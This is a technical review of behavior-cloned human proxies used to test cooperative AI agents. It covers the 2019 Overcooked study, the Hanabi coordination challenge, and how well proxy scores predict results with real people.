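# Behavior-Cloned Human Proxies for Evaluating Agents That Interact with People

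## What a human proxy is and why agents are tested on one

A human proxy is a model that imitates recorded human behavior and takes a person's place when researchers test an artificial agent. The agent may be a robot that receives objects from people, a self-driving car among human drivers, a partner in a cooperative game or a conversational assistant. Its performance depends partly on what the people around it do, so testing it requires either people or a proxy. Researchers usually build the proxy by behavior cloning (BC), which means recording people doing the task and then fitting a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation.

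Testing agents on human proxies comes from research on human-AI cooperation, which studies agents that share a goal with a human partner. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), each agent plays with other AI agents, then with a cloned human included in a cooking game's public code, and finally with real people. But according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the field increasingly tests agents on clones instead of people.

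### The trouble with people, and with copies

Tests with people take time and money. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), participants from online recruiting platforms played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent, and received $7 plus a bonus of up to $3 for about half an hour. Each payment is modest, but a precise comparison takes many games, and researchers must pay for new ones whenever they change the agent. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the card game Hanabi, gives each entrant 1,000 games with its proxies. At three rounds a session, 1,000 rounds with people would take some 330 participants and very roughly $2,300 to $3,300 in payments to test one agent. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) also lists the ethics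 approval, recruiting and coordination needed before the first game. Another laboratory that repeats the test will get different participants, with different habits.

Pairing an agent with copies of itself costs less than pairing it with people. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in self-play a policy trains with copies of itself. The copies tend to settle on private conventions. In Hanabi, for example, players see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. This code works between copies, but no human would understand it at once. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a Hanabi method that averages 24.61 points out of 25 with copies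 of itself, but that score is almost no evidence of how the agent would do with a newcomer.

### What a partner's mistake does

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go, but it can fail when agents must cooperate with people. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two very small games. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

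In the competitive game, the human wants to minimize the agent's score, so the agent plans for the worst reply. The worst reply leaves it 3 points if it goes right and fewer if it goes left, so it goes right. If the human then makes a mistake and picks the other reply, the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same points. They get the most, 8, if the agent goes left and the human then goes right. The agent goes left, assuming its partner will make the best move. The human goes left by mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

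The asymmetry is general. Write *u(a, b)* for the agent's points when it plays *a* and the human plays *b*. A competitive agent picks the *a* with the best worst case, so *u(a, b)* cannot fall below that worst case, whatever the human plays. A cooperative agent that assumes an ideal partner picks the *a* with the best best case, so a human who plays differently than assumed can only lower *u(a, b)*. Self-play pushes cooperative agents toward this risky assumption, because they only meet partners that reply as they would.

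The effect is weaker in real games, which last longer than one move and let people adjust to a partner that doesn't adapt to them. In the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did far worse with a behavior-cloned human proxy than with copies of themselves. The disadvantage also appeared with real people, but it was smaller.

Distribution shift occurs when a model encounters situations in use that differ from those in its training data. An agent trained by self-play faces it when paired with a person, and a behavior-cloned human proxy faces it when paired with an agent that makes moves no human made in the recorded data.

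Ideally, an agent would play a best response to its human partner. The best response to a policy *π* is the policy *π′* that maximizes *J(π′, π)*, the expected total reward of the pair. Researchers cannot give an optimizer a living person's policy, but they can compute an approximate best response to a clone, which is a policy on a computer. Without any human model, the aim becomes zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating without prior practice with a partner the agent has not met in training. Dizdarević and colleagues reserve that phrase for partners that come from the same training algorithm, and call the wider problem ad-hoc teamplay. The wider problem is the relevant one when the partner is a person.

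Many methods for zero-shot coordination train or test an agent with a partner population, a set of simulated partners usually made without human data. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a toolkit that generates such populations for testing, and they rate the other candidates for a test partner as follows.

| Test partner | Repeatable | Cost | Varied in style and skill | Matches the partners met in use |
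|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | no | high | yes | yes |
| Human proxies | yes | medium | no | no |
| Self-play agents | yes | low | no | no |
| Hand-written rule-based partners | yes | high | yes | yes |
| Random agents | yes | low | no | no |

Wang and colleagues also rate their own toolkit and give it the best mark in every column, so their ratings call for some caution. Their high marks for hand-written partners look generous too. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) points out that such programs are robust and predictable but limited by the programmer's knowledge of the task. Models fitted to data usually imitate people more accurately but can behave badly in situations where data are scarce.

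Kulveit and colleagues propose a limited role for human proxies, which still seems about right. They divide evaluation into three tiers: benchmarks of the AI alone for basic screening, human proxies for quick iteration on designs, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They intend proxies "not as a substitute for evaluation with real participants", because current ones, especially those built on language models, probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real users.

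### How behavior cloning works

Behavior cloning treats imitation as a classification problem. Each record is a pair: a situation *s* and the action *a* that a person took there. The model *π* receives *s* and puts out a probability for every available action. Training then adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *π*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*),

which is the average, over the *N* recorded moves, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did.

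Suppose a model predicts three recorded moves in Overcooked, where a player has six actions (four directions, standing still, and "interact"), and gives the person's actual choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The losses, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, for an average of 0.77. That is better than the ln 6, or 1.79, that a model would score by giving all six actions equal probability. If the first probability were 0.001 instead of 0.8, its loss would be 6.91 and the average would rise to 3.00, worse than uniform guessing, so one confident mistake can dominate the average. When Carroll and colleagues scored self-play agents as predictors of human moves, they had to set a floor of 0.001 under the probabilities to keep the calculation from overflowing.

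The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If people in some situation went left 70 times out of 100, the ideal clone goes left with probability 0.7.

All this concerns single moves, in situations that people reached by themselves. A test partner has to keep going for a whole game, in situations that the agent under test helps to create, and a close match to human data does not guarantee that it can. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, fitted several driver models to recordings from German motorways. Of the eight models compared, the plain behavior-cloned driver matched the human data best on average across four features (speed, acceleration, and the distance and relative speed to the car ahead). But it had a crash rate of 63 percent in simulation, while three rule-based drivers almost never crashed.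 Vehicles that accelerated at random had the second-best match, which suggests that the measure is a poor test of whether a model drives like a person.

The amount of data used to train a clone varies widely. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) clones its test partner for each Overcooked kitchen from five recorded games, or three in one kitchen. Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player Hanabi games. Even with that much data, cloned policies struggle in situations the data doesn't cover, so they trained their clone further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from its original, human-like choices.

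### Four uses of a human model

The same kind of model can do four jobs. As a training partner, it supplies the experience an agent learns from. As a test partner, it plays with a finished agent, and the result is the pair's score. In tests of conversational assistants, the test partner is a user simulator, a model that plays the customer or user. As a predictor, the model forecasts human actions but does not act on them. Dizdarević and colleagues run an optional contest in which entrants forecast moves in unseen human games and are scored by cross-entropy loss. As a teacher, the model gives feedback to a system learning what people want.

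The rest of this report covers test partners and teachers. Both stand in for a person in an evaluation, so they are judged by whether the evaluation would have come out the same with real people. A training partner has to meet a different standard, because it can be useful even when it is too unrealistic to give correct results in an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues found that likeness to human data did not consistently predict which models made good training partners. Even when they knew the exact distribution of behavior in the test, training against a different one sometimes gave better results.

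Using the same model to train and test an agent is a recurring problem. The agent may learn the model's quirks and score higher on the test because of them. In the simulations in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), agents scored highest with the human model they had trained with. Carroll and colleagues deliberately trained one agent with the test clone and treated its score as a ceiling, or "gold standard," for the other agents.

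Researchers usually split the recordings and fit separate clones for training and testing, so that an agent trained on a clone gets no unfair advantage. Carroll and colleagues did this, and *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) follows them. Jiang and colleagues also scored every agent with all the test models, including kinds it had not trained with. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their proxies on a server, where entrants can play with them only after preregistering the experiment.

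Splitting the data keeps the test clone out of training, but the two clones are still not independent. They come from the same pool of players and the same network design, so they probably share many faults. Carroll and colleagues concede that their training clone is in all likelihood closer to the test clone than to a real human. Testing with a clone therefore favors agents trained with human data over agents trained without it, and only a test with people can show by how much.

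### Reward learning and its teachers

Reward learning means inferring from human feedback what a robot or other agent should aim for. A person may compare two stretches of behavior, correct a movement, demonstrate the task or switch the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these as choices from a set of options, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts the same framework. The learner assumes that people pick options with higher reward more often, and searches for a reward that makes the observed choices likely. Benchmarks commonly replace the person with a scripted teacher, a hand-written program that answers the learner's questions from a known reward. This makes the test easy to run, and the researcher can score it by checking the learner's inference against the reward in the script. But people may not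 answer like the script. A cloned teacher, which is a human proxy trained on feedback from real people, might come closer. However, its errors can lead the learner to the wrong goal, whereas a poor test partner distorts the score of a finished agent.

### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of study help show whether proxies can do these jobs. Tests against records compare a clone with human behavior held back from its training, using cross-entropy loss or another measure of similarity. These tests are easy to run, but the crashing motorway drivers show that they are only indirect evidence of whether a proxy can do its job.

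Paired comparisons are a more direct test. Researchers score the same agents with proxies and with real people, then check whether the results agree. A common measure of agreement is rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If three agents rank A, B, C with people and A, C, B with the proxy, the usual formula (Spearman's) gives 0.5. With three agents the formula can give only four values, and a proxy that ranked them at random would agree perfectly one time in six, so the number of agents in a paired comparison matters as much as the correlation.

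In theoretical work with controlled simulation, the researcher invents the "human" and therefore knows its exact policy. The researcher clones that policy from samples and measures how much the results of a test on the clone differ from those of a test on the original. The measurement is precise, but it holds for an invented human. Studies of simulated teachers extend this question to reward learning. Researchers vary how the teacher answers, or replace the scripted teacher with a learned model, and measure the effect on the learner.

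## The 2019 Overcooked study: a cloned test partner and a check with real people

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with a behavior-cloned partner and then with 60 real people, in a cooking game that researchers still use. They wanted to know whether an agent cooperates better with people when its training includes a model of human behavior, even a crude one. They built the proxy to answer that question, not to measure its accuracy, but because they had results from both kinds of partner, the study is also an early check on the proxy.

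### The kitchen

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. The researchers built a simplified version on a grid, with two cooks and only onions, dishes and soups. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns both players 20 points and nothing else earns any, so a score of 200 means ten soups.

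The five kitchens, or layouts, differ in what makes cooperation hard. The table also gives the number of recorded human games the researchers kept for each layout and the approximate score below which they discarded a game.

| Layout | What makes cooperation hard | Lowest score kept | Games kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The space is small and the cooks collide | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 280 | 17 |
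| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get past each other on a loop | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter works better than carrying them around, but this is not obvious | 180 | 15 |

One scene from the game illustrates the kind of failure the researchers had in mind. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that needs one more onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the pair does best if the human adds the onion and the agent delivers the soup. But the human will probably reach for a dish because the soup is close. An agent that expects an ideal partner also goes for a dish, so neither adds the onion.

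### Making BC and H_Proxy

The recordings came from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A full game lasted about 1,200 timesteps. The researchers discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. This was reasonable, but it meant that the clones learned only from people who were competent and trying.

The researchers then randomly divided the games for each layout into two groups and split each game into two records, one per player. This gave about 36,000 recorded moves per layout, or 18,000 per group. They held back 15 percent of each group to check the fit, leaving about 15,000 moves to train each clone. Agents could use the clone trained on the first group, BC, during their own training. The clone trained on the second group, H_Proxy, took the person's place in the test.

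Fifteen thousand moves is not much training data, so the researchers simplified what the clones had to learn. The reinforcement learning agents received a complete map of the kitchen, while the clones received 64 numbers describing hand-picked features of the game. Most of these gave positions relative to each player: those of the other player, the closest onion, dish and soup, the closest dispensers and serving location, and the closest pot in each state from empty to ready. The rest gave the direction the player faced, whether there was an empty counter next to it, and its own position on the grid. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units, or about 8,700 adjustable weights by a simple count, turned these numbers into probabilities for the six actions. In preliminary experiments, plain behavior cloning worked better than generative adversarial imitation learning, a more elaborate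 method.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. The researchers therefore added a hand-written rule that makes a clone take a random action if it has stayed in the same position for three or more timesteps. As far as they could tell, this changed the clones' behavior only in the intended way. But it means that the simulated human was partly hand-coded, in the situations where the learned model had failed.

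For each layout, they fitted five versions of each model from different random seeds, then picked one BC and one H_Proxy by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher. A clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, so H_Proxy, which stands for the person, should play better than BC, which stands for the imitation. This makes the gap in skill realistic but not the gap in style, because two players can earn the same score with quite different habits.

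When the researchers paired each clone with itself, most of the clones scored about as well as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* still uses the 2019 study's method and recordings, training two clones per layout with a network of the same size. It trains the test clone on only 30 percent of the games.

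### The agents

The researchers trained the self-play agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Early in training, the researchers also gave small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced these to zero.

Population-based training used three agents that trained with one another. Periodically, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. Since these agents train with more than one partner, one might expect them to work better with an unfamiliar one.

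The coupled planner, which did no learning, searched for a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out the first step, observed what its partner had actually done, and planned again.

Two agents used the human model. The first, PPO_BC, was trained by reinforcement learning with BC as the second cook. Standard single-agent methods apply because BC's moves count as part of the environment. But in most layouts, agents that trained with BC from the start left the work to BC and never learned to cook well. Training therefore began with pure self-play, in which the agent cooks with a copy of itself, and BC gradually replaced the copy. In Cramped Room, the replacement began after 500,000 timesteps and was complete at 3 million. This step was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone. The second agent was a planner that used BC to predict its partner's next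 move.

They also entered BC itself as an agent, to see how far imitation alone would go.

Finally, the researchers gave a PPO agent and a planner access to H_Proxy, as a gold standard for judging the other agents. Two self-play agents can score higher together than any agent can with H_Proxy, because H_Proxy plays imperfectly. Comparing the other agents with the gold standard therefore separates the points they lose by misunderstanding their partner from those lost because the partner is weak.

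### Results with the proxy

Each agent played 400-timestep games with H_Proxy, and the researchers averaged 100 games for each of five training runs. The self-play and population-based agents did very well when paired with agents trained the same way, but far worse with H_Proxy. They struggled even to match BC, which was trained only to imitate people. PPO_BC did better than all of these and came closer to the gold standard. The remaining gap comes from training with BC but testing with H_Proxy.

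The researchers offer what they call speculative observations on how the self-play agents failed. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the top pot. People use both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved only clockwise or only counterclockwise, and collided with partners who had no such preference. PPO_BC could lead or follow, depending on what it was carrying.

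The planners could run in only two layouts because they need so much computation. The coupled planner did better with itself than the self-play agents did with themselves, but it fell far below the gold standard with H_Proxy. Much of the loss seems to have come from its assumption that its partner moves as efficiently as possible, when people play much more slowly. A planner with the exact H_Proxy model did well.

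The planner that used BC to predict H_Proxy did surprisingly badly. It often fell into a loop with its partner that lasted for the rest of the game, and earned little or nothing. BC and H_Proxy came from the same recordings and the same procedure, so they should have been fairly similar, but the difference was enough to ruin the plan. The experiment's design explains some of this. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made every player in the planning tests always choose its most probable action, and two players without any randomness can't escape a loop. PPO_BC also trained with a slightly wrong model and did well, but BC's actions varied during that training, so PPO_BC had experience with a less predictable partner.

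The planner shows that a near-zero score with a proxy can be misleading. Its result depended on a small mismatch between two clones and on a choice made to save computing time, but a reader who saw only the total would conclude that planning with a human model is useless.

### Results with people

The researchers then recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with only one type of agent (self-play, population-based or PPO_BC), which means 20 people per type if the groups were equal. This part of the study did not include the planners, the pure imitation agent or the gold standard.

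PPO_BC scored higher than both the self-play and population-based training agents in three of the five layouts, and about as well as the better of the two in the others. An analysis of variance found an effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49. If the agents were equally good, an F this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. Follow-up tests put PPO_BC ahead of self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). With some layouts and starting positions, PPO_BC and a person outscored pairs of people.

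The pattern matched the simulation, but the advantage of PPO_BC was smaller. One conference reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper noticed that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly separate in only two layouts. Another asked whether people might have learned from one layout to the next, since the order seemed to be fixed. It was fixed, which does not favor any agent but makes the differences between layouts hard to interpret, because people had more practice by the last one. The figure of 224 counts games, and each person contributed up to five, so there was probably less independent evidence than it suggests.

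The choice of which games to count also mattered. The researchers removed 41 of at most 300 games. Some were broken, for instance because the person did nothing. In many others, the person made no effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would break.

With those games included, F(2, 250) falls to 4.10. Carroll and colleagues report this as p < .01, but the standard formula gives about .018. PPO_BC remained ahead of population-based training, while its lead over self-play just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). Excluding people who are not playing the game is reasonable, but a deployed agent will encounter some of them, and H_Proxy could not have represented them because it learned from filtered games between two humans.

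### Why the gap was smaller with people

The researchers' guess is that people adapt and H_Proxy does not. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always delivered a soup by the same route, even when a person was in the way. People could learn this and move aside. Such adaptation helps self-play agents most, because they have the most peculiar habits. It helps PPO_BC less, and PPO_BC could not have learned to exploit it, because its training partner, BC, never adapts. The explanation is plausible and fits what the researchers saw in the games, but they did not test it. A later section covers human adaptation in general.

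Some of the difference between the simulation and user study results may come from changes to the agents. After both experiments were done, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but they did not repeat the user study. The agents that played with people were therefore not quite the ones in the published simulation, so the comparison is not strictly paired. The study cannot rule out this explanation, and the direction of any effect is unknown.

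A third explanation concerns the proxy and matters most for using proxies in general. BC and H_Proxy shared the filter, the 64 features and the rule for getting unstuck, as well as the pool of players and the network design. Suppose that a person's next move depends on something the features leave out, such as what the partner did ten seconds ago or where the second-closest dish is. Neither clone can take this into account. PPO_BC therefore learns to play with a partner that ignores it, and its score suffers for this with real people but not with H_Proxy. The self-play agents don't benefit from the resemblance between the two clones. The simulated test was therefore easier for PPO_BC than the human one, as Carroll and colleagues suspected.

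It is hard to tell from the 2019 results alone how large this advantage can be, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers gives a hint. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) scored agents with a panel of 20 simulated partners. Half were held-out behavior clones, and half were hand-built models that reason about what their partner is doing and have adjustable human-like flaws. Agents trained with a mixture of both kinds scored significantly higher on this panel than agents trained with clones alone, though the two groups did about equally well on a set of hand-written tests. The researchers think the mixture-trained agents probably scored higher because the panel was also a mixture of the two kinds, and so resembled their training.

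*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which used the 2019 H_Proxy clones as test partners, found that the clones' games cover only a small part of the range that human players' games cover. The paper's agents, which trained without human data, also scored far higher with the clones than any previously reported agents, so training without human data can do better than the weak self-play results of 2019.

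The proxy's one clear success is that PPO_BC outperformed the two other agent types both with H_Proxy and with people. This is some evidence in the proxy's favor, but with three agent types, a random guess at the best one would have been right a third of the time. The study does not establish that H_Proxy could rank agents that perform more similarly, or that the size of an agent's lead with H_Proxy predicts the size of its lead with people. If anything, the results suggest that the size of the lead with H_Proxy does not predict the size with people.

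### Human behavior, or just variety?

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether PPO_BC did better because it had seen more situations in training, and not because BC resembled a person. BC acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it takes its partner into many more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it did not help. Planners can cope with any situation because they compute a new plan each time, yet they also did worse without a model of their partner.

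The first reason has held up less well than the second. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately in each of the same five layouts, then paired them with one another. In Coordination Ring, the agents averaged 214 points with copies of themselves and 96 with each other. The researchers then repeated the training but started each game from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves and saw no human data, but their average with each other rose to 198. In Counter Circuit it rose from 59 to 140, and in Forced Coordination from 138 to 193.

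A large part of the trouble with self-play in these kitchens therefore comes from unfamiliar situations, and varied training removes much of it. Gessler and colleagues did not test their agents with people or with a cloned human, so their result does not show that PPO_BC's advantage would disappear, but it does make the objection much stronger than it looked in 2019. The planner evidence still counts against the objection, although it comes from two layouts, and the planner with the imperfect model of its partner also did badly.

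If agents in these kitchens differ mostly in how they handle unfamiliar situations, almost any partner with varied behavior might have ranked them similarly, and H_Proxy's success would be little evidence that it resembles people. H_Proxy also isn't especially good at finding unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents in the 2019 study's public demonstration, including those trained with a human model. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, the agents stopped making progress when a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters.

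Knott and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot by testing agents in situations where the right move is obvious to a person. For example, a partner might stand still, so that the agent has to take over its work, or a finished soup might be sitting on a counter. No agent they trained passed more than 65 percent of the tests. When they started training games from situations in human recordings, the agents passed more of the tests, but their average score with the simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Judging by the average alone would have led to rejecting a change that made the agents more robust.

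They had first tried to measure robustness with real partners, but the results were so noisy and people differed so much that they could learn little without a huge number of participants, so they turned to written tests. The 2019 user study has the same problem. Its sixty participants were enough to detect a large difference between agent types, but probably too few to show how well a proxy's scores agree with real people's.

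## Tests against recorded human behavior

The easiest way to check a proxy is to test whether it predicts human moves held out of its training data. The simplest measure is action-prediction accuracy, the share of moves for which the model's most probable action matches the person's.

No model can predict human actions with 100 percent accuracy, because people do different things in the same situation. If 70 out of 100 people go left, the best possible accuracy is 70 percent. A clone that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 achieves this, but so does a model that is certain everyone goes left. Cross-entropy loss distinguishes the two, because it heavily penalizes the certain model for each of the 30 people who went right. Researchers can also let the model play and compare statistics of its games, such as how often it gives a hint, with those of human games.

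### The Hanabi recordings

Dizdarević and colleagues applied all of these checks to the proxies in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which uses the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per color, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores zero, however many cards it has placed, and a perfect game scores 25.

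The recordings come from the website hanab.live and include 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies that they learn and combine. They play well, averaging 23.09 points in two-player games and 22.94 in three-player games.

The lowest scores in the two sets are 1 and 2. In more than 100,000 games, some players should have lost all three lives and scored zero, so a filter almost certainly removed those games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* gives an idea of how many there might have been. It analyzes 425 other two-player games from the same site, at all skill levels, with an average score of only 18.52. Of these, 87 scored below 13. If the rest averaged about as much as the games the challenge has made public, nearly all of the 87 must have scored zero, which would be about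 one game in five. The challenge's proxies therefore imitate people's more successful games.

### Cloning, then practice with a penalty

Dizdarević and colleagues first cloned the players with a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a memory of the game so far, which it needs because the meaning of a hint depends on what came before it. At each turn, it receives what one player has seen and done and predicts that player's next action, out of 20 possible actions with two players or 30 with three. They shuffled the colors at random during training, since the rules treat all colors alike.

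After each pass through the data, they had the clone play 5,000 games with a copy of itself and kept the version with the highest average score. So they selected even the plain clones for playing well rather than for predicting people accurately.

The plain clones were still unreliable. When the two-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of games. The three-player clones, which had less than half as much data, did so in 76 and 66 percent. The researchers therefore trained all four clones further with reinforcement learning, using this objective, which the training tries to make as small as possible:

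*L*(*θ*) = (1 − *λ*) · *L*_IPPO(*θ*) + *λ* · *D*_KL(*π*_BC ‖ *π_θ*)

Here *π_θ* is the policy in training, with adjustable weights *θ*. It starts as a copy of the original clone, *π*_BC, which doesn't change.

*L*_IPPO is the loss for independent proximal policy optimization. This is the standard algorithm from the 2019 Overcooked study, except that each player learns from its own view of the game and treats the other players as part of the environment. This term rewards higher scores. Training on it alone would be ordinary self-play starting from a human-like policy.

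*D*_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the clone:

*D*_KL = Σ *π*_BC(*a* | *τ*) · ln [*π*_BC(*a* | *τ*) / *π_θ*(*a* | *τ*)],

summed over the available actions *a*, where *τ* is everything the player has seen and done so far. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

*λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on staying close to the clone relative to scoring. The researchers used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

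The penalty strongly discourages the new policy from abandoning moves the clone makes often, but it does little to preserve unusual ones. Suppose that in some situation the clone plays a card with probability 0.7 and gives a hint with probability 0.3. The divergence is 0.15 if the new policy shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.78 if it shifts to 0.99 and 0.01. But if the clone makes a certain move once in a hundred times and the new policy cuts this to once in a thousand, the divergence is only 0.014. The penalty also cannot restore moves that the clone failed to learn.

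### Better players, slightly worse predictors

The extra training nearly eliminated the severe failures. The table shows how the four finished proxies performed when paired with copies of themselves, and how well they predicted held-out human moves.

| Proxy | Zero scores, plain clone | Zero scores, finished proxy | Average score (gain over clone) | Accuracy on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
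| Two-player, first | 11.42% | 0.10% | 22.55 (+3.0) | 0.63 |
| Two-player, second | 17.70% | 0.04% | 22.97 (+4.0) | 0.63 |
| Three-player, first | 75.82% | 0.34% | 20.88 (+15.7) | 0.43 |
| Three-player, second | 66.02% | 0.20% | 21.21 (+13.9) | 0.44 |

The proxies predicted human moves less accurately than their clones did. With two players, accuracy was 0.03 lower for one proxy and 0.08 lower for the other. With three players, average accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Dizdarević and colleagues still consider the fit good, since there are often several reasonable moves. With two players, the person's actual move was among the proxy's four most probable actions 95 percent of the time.

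The researchers then trained one two-player clone further with eight different values of *λ*. The plain clone's accuracy on the test games was 0.674.

| *λ* | Accuracy on human moves | Zero scores in 5,000 games | Perfect scores in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 0.433 | 0 | 247 |
| 0.08 | 0.571 | 0 | 1,351 |
| 0.13 | 0.605 | 0 | 1,599 |
| 0.20 | 0.634 | 0 | 1,821 |
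| 0.30 | 0.656 | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.50 | 0.663 | 21 | 1,280 |
| 0.70 | 0.668 | 113 | 1,166 |

Without the penalty, accuracy fell by half. The agent trained this way never scored zero with its copies but did badly with the original clone, so it had evidently moved to a private code. Accuracy detects this kind of failure well. But it changed by only 0.012 between *λ* = 0.30 and *λ* = 0.70, while the number of ruined games rose from 3 to 113. The proxy with the best accuracy was also the one that most often lost the whole game.

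### Two statistics and one annotated game

To see whether the proxies also play like people, the researchers compared 50,000 proxy games with the recordings on two statistics. Information per played card is the share of a card's two attributes, color and number, that the player knew when playing it. In two-player games, it was 0.44 for people, and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. Communicativeness is the share of turns with a hint token available on which the player gives a hint. It was 0.47 for people, and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies. In three-player games, the proxies' figures were also within 0.03 of the human ones.

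These matches are weaker evidence than they appear. Both statistics are averages over whole games, so a proxy could use hints at the right rate even if its hints carried different meanings from people's. The researchers also reported the statistics only for people and proxies. Without the same figures for an agent that plays nothing like a person, it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.02 is small.

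They also checked every move in one proxy game and judged that 88 percent followed the H-Group conventions. Most of the mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, which they considered very human. They did not annotate any human games for comparison, so it's unclear whether people would score higher or lower.

A stronger check paired the finished proxies with the plain clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two finished proxies. An agent built from the same clone but without the penalty scored only 3.99 with its copies and 6.93 with the proxies. The proxies and the clones therefore still share conventions. But both learned them from the same recordings, so the proxies would also lack any human habit that the clones missed.

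### The conventions a clone can lose

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* looks for such missing habits in Hanabi. Its measure starts with the exact probability that playing a certain card will fail, given the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints so far. If people fail much less often than that, they must be getting information from somewhere else, presumably from conventions.

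The clearest example is a move the community calls a finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different card that no hint has touched. If the hint carried only its literal meaning, these plays should fail 69.6 percent of the time after a color hint, but in the human games they failed 5.7 percent of the time.

The study then cloned human play from 1,700 of the challenge's public games. The most common convention is to play a newly drawn card right after the partner hints its color. The clone learned this very well, beating the literal prediction by 59.9 percentage points, about as much as a strong AI agent that had learned without human data. But when a color hint touched a different card, people beat the literal prediction by 61.3 points, while the clone did 5.7 points worse. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about that card,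 it failed 95.5 percent of the time.

The study's explanation is that the clone loses whatever is rare in the data, and the unhinted plays make up only about one percent of plays in each category. As a control, the study cloned the AI agent itself. The correlation between the clone's profile of conventions and the original's rose from 0.842 with 1,858 games to 0.967 with 20,000.

These findings may not fully apply to the challenge's own proxies, which learned from more than 50 times as many two-player games. According to the study, rare conventions might survive at that scale. The test may also have been unfair to the human clone. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so it was tested with the AI agent, which hardly ever uses finesses. A person who read a finesse into that agent's hints might have misplayed too. Still, this is the most detailed evidence on what Hanabi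 clones preserve, and it suggests that their overall resemblance to people may come mostly from common moves.

### The leaderboard

In the challenge, an agent plays 1,000 games with the two-player proxies, 1,000 with the three-player proxies, or both. The table gives the results the organizers published in 2025. Prediction loss is cross-entropy on held-out two-player human games, and lower is better.

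| Agent | Two-player score | Two-player prediction loss | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | 1.33 | not entered |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
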